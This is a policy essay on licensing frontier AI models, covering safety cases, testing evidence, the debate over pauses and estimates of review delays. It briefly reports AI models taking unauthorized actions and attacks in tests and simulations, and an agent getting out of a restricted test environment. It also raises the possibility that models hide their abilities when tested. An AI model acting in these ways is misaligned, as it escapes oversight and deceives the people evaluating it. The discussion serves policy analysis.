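Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model can't fake breaking into a network 12 times, so the Zero Energy results are good evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that fails the same test may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or its testers may have given it the wrong tools. Tests are therefore better suited to a blocking power, where the government usually has to show danger, than to a license, where the developer has to show safety.

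Evidence from real use can fill part of the gap. OpenAI replayed some internal tasks on which one of its models had pursued prohibited actions, adding a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Replayed tasks are more realistic than invented tests, but a company can replay only the kinds of misbehavior it has already noticed. Simulations can also provide evidence. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A regulator would still have to decide how closely a simulation resembles ordinary work.

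### Whether outsiders can judge the evidence

FDA statisticians check how companies analyze their trials, and the FAA's own pilots fly new aircraft. Governments can do some of this checking for AI too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it.

Salvador proposes giving the regulator full access to a model's weights so that it could repeat any of the developer's experiments. The regulator would choose which ones to repeat without telling the developer, and would keep some tests private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies also have a commercial reason to submit honest evidence, since they earn most from their newest products and need the regulator's trust for their next application. Salvador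 thinks the same is true of AI developers, because newer models overtake an old one within a year. Boeing depends less on new designs, which may help explain why it misled the FAA about the 737 MAX.

This argument is about fraud and does little to settle honest disagreement. Statisticians who disagree about a drug trial can appeal to shared conventions about randomization and error rates, but AI has few such conventions. If one expert thinks a month of attempted misuse is enough to test a safeguard and another wants a year, neither can point to a record of past approvals to show who is right.

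Outside testing also creates risks. An agency that held the weights of every frontier model would be an obvious target for thieves. Even without holding those weights, the AI Security Institute had to publish an incident report after agents took unauthorized actions during a routine cyber test. In October 2026, it described changes to make its testing more secure.

For now, companies mostly judge their own evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

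### Safety cases

Many of these difficulties come from treating safety as the result of a test. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, and it shows where it relies on opinion. Engineers have used safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. They often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and a piece of evidence at the end of each branch.

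*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and want to rethink its foundations.

Companies have begun to use safety cases. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, one policy already required an "affirmative case" that the developer had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational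 north star", saying that new abilities at each level make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It also said that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Claims like that are well suited to a safety case because anyone with access can order a halt and time it. But OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, a decision that officials would make under a license.

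### A safety case for one claim

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer, has improved its model's safeguards and wants to show that the model, when used through the company's own website, gives a beginner no meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen. A short version of its case might have eight steps.

| Step | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tamarack has considered every important way the model could help | Biosecurity specialists write and criticize a list | Judgment |
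| 2. The model raises beginners' success rate on harmless practice tasks by no more than 2 percentage points | A randomized trial against people who have only the internet | Test |
| 3. An increase of 2 points is too small to matter | Officials choose the limit | Judgment |
| 4. The practice tasks are a fair substitute for the dangerous work | Specialists compare the skills involved | Judgment |
| 5. Skilled testers can't get past the safeguards in a month | Repeated attempts by hired experts | Test |
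| 6. Real attackers will be no more skilled or persistent | Records of past misuse | Judgment |
| 7. The model did not hide its abilities in steps 2 and 5 | Extra training to bring them out, and study of the model's internal workings | Partly test, partly judgment |
| 8. Nobody will steal the weights and remove the safeguards | Attempted break-ins by hired experts | Partly test, partly judgment |

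The trial in step 2 would be hard to run well. Say Tamarack recruits 400 people with internet access and gives half of them the model as well. If 10% succeed without the model and 12% succeed with it, the observed increase is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8 points. That result is consistent both with no effect and with a model that nearly doubles a beginner's chances. To reduce the margin of error to 2 points, Tamarack would need about 1,700 people in each group, more than in a typical Phase 3 drug trial. Even then, the trial could support Tamarack's claim only if the two groups did about equally well.

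The judgments matter at least as much. If step 4 is wrong, even a perfect trial shows only that the model doesn't help people with the practice tasks. Officials can ask specialists whether step 4 is right, but they can't test it directly, because that would mean letting beginners try to make a pathogen.

Salvador describes a proposal to give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine the probabilities. If all eight independent steps have to hold and officials are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the whole case is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. If they are 99% sure of each, it rises to 92%. It isn't obvious how officials would arrive at 95% or 99% for a step like the first, and a precise total could make guesses look like a measurement.

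The steps are not really independent, either. If step 5 fails and a few people get past the safeguards, Tamarack might still notice them and close their accounts, so the calculation may be too pessimistic. But if step 7 fails, steps 2 and 5 probably fail with it, since both rely on the model having performed as well as it could. Similarly, damage to one part of an airplane's tail can disable three hydraulic systems if they all run through it.

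Writing the case down still helps because officials who disagree with Tamarack can say which step they reject, and Tamarack can try to improve that step. A single safety score would give them much less detail to discuss.

### A strict standard or a lenient one

If an agency demanded proof of all eight steps, it would have to refuse Tamarack's application, and presumably every other frontier model, because nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete. If it instead accepted expert opinion wherever tests couldn't supply proof, it could approve almost anything, and the public might take the license to mean more than it did.

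A lenient test can be worse than no test if it examines the wrong thing. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The product killed more than 100 people. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by requiring high scores on standard tests that have little to do with catastrophic harm. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety for this reason.

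Some supporters of licensing would refuse a license to any model that developers can't show is safe, and they may argue that people shouldn't be using such a model yet. That argument is reasonable for a model that might kill millions of people, but less persuasive for one that is slightly better than models already on sale, since refusing it would do little to reduce the danger.

Another reply is that licensing would lead developers to produce better evidence. Carpenter and Ezell noted that a regulator usually sets a higher bar than a company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to do more testing. Even imperfect evidence has some value. In a January 2024 memo, *FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute argued that requiring companies to keep records makes them examine their own work and gives the government something to enforce later. That is a good argument for requiring documents,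 but a registration or audit law could require the same ones.

Staged release would let a developer gather evidence gradually, as drug trials do. Tamarack might first offer its model to a few hundred vetted organizations, then to 10,000 customers, and then to everyone. If none of the 10,000 causes a serious incident in a month, Tamarack can be 95% confident that the monthly rate is below about 3 per 10,000 users. But at that rate, 100 million users would cause 30,000 incidents a month. The early customers may also be more law-abiding than the general public. Staged release therefore reveals common faults, such as bad medical advice, but does little to rule out rare and terrible ones. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because a developer can't restrict access again after publishing the weights.

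The most promising reply may be to require more evidence for more capable models. The developer of a weak model could show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which takes far less work than Tamarack's eight steps. Only a developer whose model had the ability, or might have it, would need to prove that its safeguards worked.

Company policies already impose conditions somewhat like those of a license. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability, and also during development if the level is "Critical".

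OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how such a rule can deal with uncertainty. A model is Critical for hacking if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When early tests were inconclusive, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level and strengthened its safeguards. On September 1, 2026, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. A licensing agency could adopt the same rule and treat a model as dangerous until the developer had ruled that out. An uncertain result would then lead to stricter requirements, but not automatically to a refusal.

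The agency would still have to decide which safeguards are enough at the top level, where it would have the least experience. It might also have little time to learn. AI models took about seven months to go from first beating the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network to reliably beating its hardened one.

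## What supporters and opponents expected licensing to do to the pace of development

A license that required evidence developers could not yet produce would delay at least some models. People who argued about licensing from 2023 onward disagreed about how long the delays would be and whether they were bad. A few later changed their positions, most obviously Sam Altman.

### The six-month pause letter

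In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the Senate hearing that May, Hawley asked the witnesses whether the signers were right (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

Hawley described the letter as a moratorium on "any further AI development." Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported more research on making AI trustworthy. Marcus himself favored a narrower restriction than the letter did. He wanted to hold back mass deployment until developers had good safety cases, but was not sure that anyone needed to stop training the next model.

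Altman answered that "the frame of the letter is wrong" (the rush transcript prints his answer under Hawley's name). OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. A six-month pause would therefore have affected OpenAI very little. Altman objected that nobody knew what would happen when the pause ended. The companies might pause for another six months, or make up some rules then. He preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar clock pause." He expected OpenAI to someday find something it didn't understand and need to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

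Depending on the safety standard, Altman's alternative could delay a developer for longer than the letter's six-month pause, because a developer that couldn't meet the standard would have to wait until it could.

The other speakers doubted that a pause was possible or wise. Montgomery questioned whether it was practical. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that he favored safeguards but not "a flat stop sign." Booker said nobody would pause, because the companies were in a race and no one could enforce a pause. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem.

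Booker's point counts against a voluntary pause, but a licensing agency could enforce a pause. This helps explain why some supporters of a pause became interested in licensing and some opponents of a pause distrusted it.

### Supporters who denied that a license was a pause

Most supporters at the 2023 hearings presented licensing as a condition for continuing AI development. Blumenthal opened the first hearing by saying that sensible safeguards "are not in opposition to innovation," since people have to trust a technology before they will accept it. In July, Russell went further, saying that safety and innovation did not truly conflict because an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

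Russell's claim is persuasive about the long run, since an airline industry whose planes crashed often would not have grown very large. But it doesn't settle whether licensing could delay a safe and useful model for months while its application awaited review. Requiring the predictability that Russell wanted would have ruled out every large language model of 2023.

In September 2026, OpenAI itself made the argument about trust. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that safety "is what allows progress to go further" and that people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust. ChatGPT's popularity is some evidence against this. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used it each week, and they had started before any license existed to reassure them. Trust may matter more to hospitals, banks and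 governments than to people using AI for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

The Center for AI Policy tried to spare most developers a wait for licensing review, through the fast track in its 2024 bill and the $1 billion exemption in its 2025 bill. The center could fairly say that neither bill would pause the AI industry, but that claim was harder to defend for companies at the frontier, because the 2024 bill could have interrupted a training run and came close to banning the most dangerous systems.

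### Supporters who welcomed delay

Some advocates of a pause thought regulation should follow it. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. It also called for new regulatory authorities and a system of auditing and certification, and the pause was meant to provide time to start building them.

Others wanted to achieve the pause through the license itself. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, proposed an international agency that would have to approve large training runs and deployments, and would allow powerful general systems only if someone could guarantee their safety. No developer can currently give that guarantee, so the requirement would act as a pause on those systems. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors published in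 October 2024, aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by licensing AI developers.

These groups and the Center for AI Policy could support much of the same legislation while hoping for different results. A bill that left the safety standard to a future agency would let both think they had won. It would also give opponents a reason to suspect that licensing described as "not a pause" would lead to one later.

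By 2026 many people in the industry wanted the ability to slow development, though not necessarily through licensing. That July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's proposal for a fixed wait before using a new model in AI research would impose a delay openly, whereas a license might cause one as a side effect.

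### Opponents who expected harmful delay

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in June 2023 that big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can." In a manifesto that October, he added that any slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, had called the licensing proposals part of a "war on computation."

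Open-source developers had a somewhat different worry. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded in July 2023 to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He thought strict licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to work on the best models. He worried less that the leading companies would move slowly than that most other people might be unable to work on such models at all.

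Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, made the most detailed argument about delay. In June 2026, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected companies. Ball disclosed that OpenAI was about to hire him.

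Ball thought the delay would hurt developers financially. A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of waiting would shorten its most profitable period. Companies were building data centers on the assumption that they could sell AI to the whole world, and he thought investors might panic if the government allowed only a hundred customers. The damage could then spread to the nuclear, gas and battery companies that expected to supply those data centers. Ball also thought a delay could make AI less safe, because developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model.

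How much revenue a developer would lose to a review depends on whose models have to wait. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer, normally has 16 weeks before a rival releases something as good. If a review takes 8 weeks and the rival doesn't need one, Tamarack loses half of that time. If the rival also waits 8 weeks, Tamarack still gets its 16 weeks, but they start later. It would lose some money even then, because its chips and staff cost the same while it waits and cheaper models below the threshold keep improving. The loss would therefore be greatest if the government held up one company at a time, as it did in June 2026, or if the strongest rival was abroad.

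Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every request for general release until they had a safety standard, because they didn't know what would satisfy them. That was too pessimistic, unless officials very quickly chose a standard and didn't publish it. Fable returned on July 1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 after getting what it described as a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

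Ball considered the government's fears legitimate and supported some regulation. He wanted private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, to check whether each company followed its own safety plan. He was willing to consider requiring large labs to get a certificate from such an auditor before operating, which would amount to licensing the company rather than each model.

Some officials had changed their minds more abruptly than Ball. According to him, a draft executive order seven months earlier had dismissed AI's catastrophic risks as a "purely speculative suspicion."

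### The China argument

The most common objection to delay is that China would not wait. Supporters of regulation raised it as early as opponents did. When Welch asked in May 2023 about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Blumenthal cited America's adversaries as a reason to reject a pause. A few weeks later, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

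By May 2025 the argument had become the main theme of a Senate hearing. Ted Cruz opened with a case against European-style rules (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American economy was now more than 50% larger because of technology and shale oil and gas. He added that European companies received only 6% of global AI start-up funding.

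Cruz's figures are weak evidence about licensing AI. The gap between the American and European economies had been growing for three decades, while the EU's AI Act became law only in 2024. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones, but not to wait for government approval. The figures might show that heavy regulation in general harms an economy, but Europe differs from the United States in many other ways, and Cruz himself gave shale part of the credit.

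How much a license would help China depends on whether developers need it to train a model or only to release one. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, produce a new generation of models every six months, and have to wait two months for each review. If they can train the next generation during the review, their released models will stay four months ahead instead of six, but development itself will not slow. If they need the agency's decision before they can start the next training run, they will lose two months in every generation, and the lead will be gone after three generations. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a license to train than against a license to release. Marcus drew a similar distinction in 2023, saying that the country needed to continue research to keep pace with foreign rivals but could still be careful about releasing models to huge numbers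 of people.

The argument also assumes that Chinese developers face no delays. Since August 2023 they have had to go through a government review before offering chatbots to the public, although officials are mainly concerned with political content. The United States can also protect its lead in ways other than speed. OpenAI, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), called for stronger export controls on chips and described leadership in computing as a safety strategy. A larger lead gives the country more time for reviews.

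Welch thought good American rules might even be an advantage, because a country that had worked out its own rules would have more influence over other countries' rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, took nearly the opposite view at a G20 meeting in September 2026, telling foreign ministers that the worst outcome was to fail to take advantage of AI and be left behind. Huang was talking more about adopting AI than inventing it, and he has a financial interest in its adoption because Nvidia sells AI chips.

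### Critics who expected too little effect

Other critics feared that a license would change almost nothing. At the May 2023 hearing, Marcus warned of rules that worked like "greenwashing," with the government appearing to act but only keeping small companies out. Blumenthal said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and included the FDA among the agencies he had in mind. Hartzog similarly complained about box-checking, and the AI Now Institute warned about "check-box certification."

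A license could also make a dangerous project look respectable. If officials approve a training run they don't understand, the developer can tell investors, customers and juries that the government found it acceptable. People who wanted much stronger measures had the most reason to worry about this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments prevent it, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If he is right about the danger, an agency should reject every application, but one set up to grant licenses would be under constant pressure to approve some.

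OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

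### Altman's changes of position

In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. On May 8, 2025, he was asked in the Senate how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. He replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to a machine-generated transcript on Coconote.

Lima-Strong summarized the answer as a rejection of any requirement for developers to vet their systems before release, which is broader than what the question asked. Someone could oppose a heavy-handed approval process and still accept mandatory tests, or even a quick and narrow license. But Altman did not mention his earlier proposal or explain how it differed. He also said of government standards for AI, "I don't think we need it," though he said they could be helpful. In 2023 he had wanted models to meet safety standards before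 training. Now he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

Marcus, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called this an about-face and treated it as a reason not to trust Altman. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford compared the two testimonies and asked what had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, which includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That seems likely, since Fortune (2025) described the senators that day as largely friendly and deferential, and the hearing was about how to beat China.

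Altman might have replied that he meant his license for models approaching AGI, and that those of 2025 were not close enough. That defense became harder to make in June 2026, when OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that it could see early signs of recursive self-improvement, yet still opposed giving officials the power to approve or block a release. The same week, Altman asked Congress to reject required approvals and spend more on government testing, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

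OpenAI had already held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure and let the administration review Astra before release. In *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman told Axios that the Astra review was voluntary, "but we of course did it," and called the process productive. He thought Congress had failed to act since 2023 partly because people found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

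That September, Altman began to argue for slowing down. He supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier, and two days later he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* that Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. In an essay a few days earlier, Lehane had called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

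On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. But Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

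A rule that bars developers from going further until they have shown that they have adequate safeguards is close to the license Altman described in 2023, except that it involves no agency. In 2025 he opposed both slowing down and government approval. By late 2026 he accepted slowing down, but he had not returned to supporting an agency that could refuse permission.

OpenAI had a practical reason to want common rules. After one of its AI agents got out of a restricted test environment that September, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time, which it said came "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but it may lose very little if they all have to slow down.

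### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could answer some of the disputed questions, at least roughly, including how long a review would take, whether developers could keep training in the meantime, and how quickly Chinese companies would catch up. Andreessen and PauseAI would presumably agree that a strict license would slow development a good deal, but they disagree about whether that would be bad.

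Two people with the same values could disagree about whether to review a new model because they estimate the chance of disaster differently. Suppose the model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, so that a 60-day review would lead to about 1,600 deaths the model could have prevented. Suppose also that the model might cause a disaster that kills 10 million people, and that the review would prevent half of such disasters. The review would then save more lives than it loses if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 3,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million may oppose the review, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 may support it.

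People who agreed on every number could still reach different conclusions. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or who gives extra weight to the survival of humanity, would accept the review at lower odds. Someone who cares a great deal about people's freedom to use a technology would want higher odds before making them wait.

In October 2026, Sam Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having control over how they use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He would not give up those benefits or that control for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation,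 and he rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one lab should hold it and share out the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules covered only frontier models.

Somebody has to decide how much harm is worth accepting, because evidence alone can't settle it. In its June blueprint, OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI should come from democratic processes and not from any one lab. Under the same blueprint, though, each developer would have decided whether to release its own models.

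## How much delay a license would cause

A license requirement can delay a model because the developer has to prepare evidence, officials have to reach a decision, and they may refuse. Congress has the most control over the wait for a decision, because it can set a deadline and pay for more reviewers. It has much less control over how long it takes to produce good evidence.

### Preparing evidence, waiting and refusal

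Gathering evidence delays a release only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it, although no law required that. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for ways around them. A company with 10,000 such chips could do that search in about three days, so more computing power can speed up automated tests. It can't do much to shorten a trial with human volunteers or a month of attempted break-ins by experts.

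How long officials take to decide depends on their staff, the number of applications and the deadline, if there is one. Some of this wait can overlap with the developer's own work. If officials get access to a model while the developer is still running its final tests, a four-week review might add no delay.

Officials may reject some applications outright, but they would probably return many for changes. Suppose a review takes 3 months and officials return one application in four. A developer whose application is returned needs 2 months to fix the model and another 3 for a second review, which the model always passes. The average wait is 3 + 0.25 × 5, or 4.25 months, but three developers in four wait 3 months and the fourth waits 8. Because developers can't know in advance which wait they will face, some may drop a risky project before applying, and outsiders won't hear about it.

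### A license to release and a license to train

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer, finishes a new model every 4 months and each review takes 3 months. If it needs a license only to release a model, the models it finishes in months 4, 8 and 12 go on sale in months 7, 11 and 15. Each model is 3 months late, but Tamarack still releases three a year, as long as it trains the next model while officials review the last one.

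If Tamarack can't start its next model until the review ends, each cycle takes 7 months, with 4 to make the model and 3 to review it. Tamarack then produces models at 4/7, or 57%, of its former rate. With a 10-month review, the FDA's target for a standard drug application, the cycle takes 14 months and the rate falls to 29%. In general, if a model takes T months to make and R months to review, the rate falls to T/(T + R) of what it was without review.

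The difference in delay between the two rules grows with each model. Under the release license, Tamarack's tenth model is 3 months late, like its first. Under the rule that stops training, each review also delays every later model, so the tenth arrives 30 months late.

A long review causes problems even when the developer keeps training new models. With a 10-month review, the model Tamarack finishes in month 4 goes on sale in month 14. By then the company has finished two newer models, which its own staff may already be using. The agency would also have two or three of Tamarack's applications open at any time. If it could handle only one per company, Tamarack would release a model every 10 months instead of every 4. A release license therefore leaves the rate of releases unchanged only if the agency can complete reviews as often as developers complete models.

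A law might also stop only some of the work on the next model. If Tamarack could do 2 of its 4 months of work during a 3-month review, by preparing data and running small experiments, the cycle would be 5 months and the rate 80%. The delay would depend heavily on how Congress defined "training."

These calculations assume that every model takes the same time to make, every review takes the same time and officials always approve. They leave out lost revenue, some of which would have paid for the next training run. They also leave out the possibility that developers would learn less from users, which could make the next model slower to build or less safe. On the other hand, a 43% fall in the number of models probably means a smaller fall in the rate at which AI improves. A company that releases fewer models has longer to buy chips and find better methods before each release, so it may make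 a bigger improvement each time.

### How often companies release models

The 4-month figure is a rough compromise. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, to GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Counting GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which came out two days apart, as one release, OpenAI made six releases in the 392 days after GPT-5, or one about every 65 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 five months later, in November. But OpenAI took almost 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

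Four months is therefore too long an estimate of the time between OpenAI's numbered updates and much too short an estimate of the time between generations. The table gives the result for each interval if all work on the next model must stop during the review.

| Time between models | Rate with a 3-month review | Rate with a 10-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40% | 17% |
| 4 months | 57% | 29% |
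| 13 months | 81% | 57% |

How a law defines a new model may matter as much as the length of the review. With a 3-month review, a law that covered every update would cut the rate by more than half, while one that covered only new generations would cut it by about a fifth. The narrower law would be easier to evade, since a developer could call a large improvement an update.

Release dates also can't show how long a model takes to make, because companies work on several models at once and some updates are older models with further training. The table gives a plausible range, not a forecast.

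### New drugs after 1962

The best historical evidence on approval and delay comes from drugs. In a 1973 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the 1962 amendments, which made drug makers prove that their products worked. Using data from before 1962, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year under the old law. They actually introduced about 16 a year.

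Peltzman blamed the amendments for essentially the whole difference. He found that patients lost more because good drugs never arrived than they saved by not buying useless ones, and he put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed Peltzman's methods in the same journal in 1975, and Peltzman defended them in a reply. One weakness is that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to allow for this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, American regulation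 roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but much smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

Another problem is that some of the missing drugs may have been useless, and Congress meant to keep those off the market. Peltzman inferred from sales that few drugs introduced before 1962 were useless, reasoning that buyers would have stopped buying them. But by 1984 the FDA had reviewed products approved under the old law and found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many of those were old drugs or combinations of drugs, so this doesn't refute Peltzman's estimate for new ones, but it suggests that buyers are worse judges than he assumed.

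Most of the loss Peltzman described came from drugs that never reached patients, and a smaller part came from the time applications spent at the FDA. Stricter evidence requirements made each drug more expensive to develop, so companies developed fewer. A strict AI license could have the same effect on developers that can barely afford a frontier model. The time between application and decision is the easiest delay to measure, but it would not account for models that were never developed because of the license.

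Waiting can also prevent harm. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data, and each request extended the time she had to decide. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey was working under the law as it stood before the 1962 amendments, so the case supports review before sale more than it supports the amendments.

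The FDA's delay on thalidomide helped partly because patients abroad were already taking the drug, and the harm to them supplied the evidence while Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, waited. If an American company has the strongest model in the world and nobody outside the company can use it, a few extra months may reveal very little unless somebody uses them to test the model.

### User fees and faster reviews

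By the 1980s, patients and drug companies were complaining about how long the FDA took to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. It spent much of the money on reviewers. According to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The fees can't explain all of the decline, because approval times were already falling before the fees began, but times fell much faster afterward.

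Faster review doesn't seem to have let through many more dangerous drugs. The same auditors found that companies later withdrew for safety reasons about 3% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. But the deadlines may have done some harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

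For AI, this suggests that the wait for a decision would depend largely on money and management. An agency with enough qualified reviewers could probably decide in weeks. But fees did little to shorten clinical trials, and they would do as little to help an AI developer that doesn't know how to show its model is safe.

### The executive order of June 2026

The United States got some experience of its own with government testing of AI models in the summer of 2026, though without a licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency would decide, based on classified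 tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model was covered, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not before the model's release, as people often describe it. The government would help choose these partners. The order doesn't limit how long they may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order might also cause no delay, if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway.

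The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." It doesn't cover what happens if officials find a serious danger or need more time. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Nevertheless, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules.

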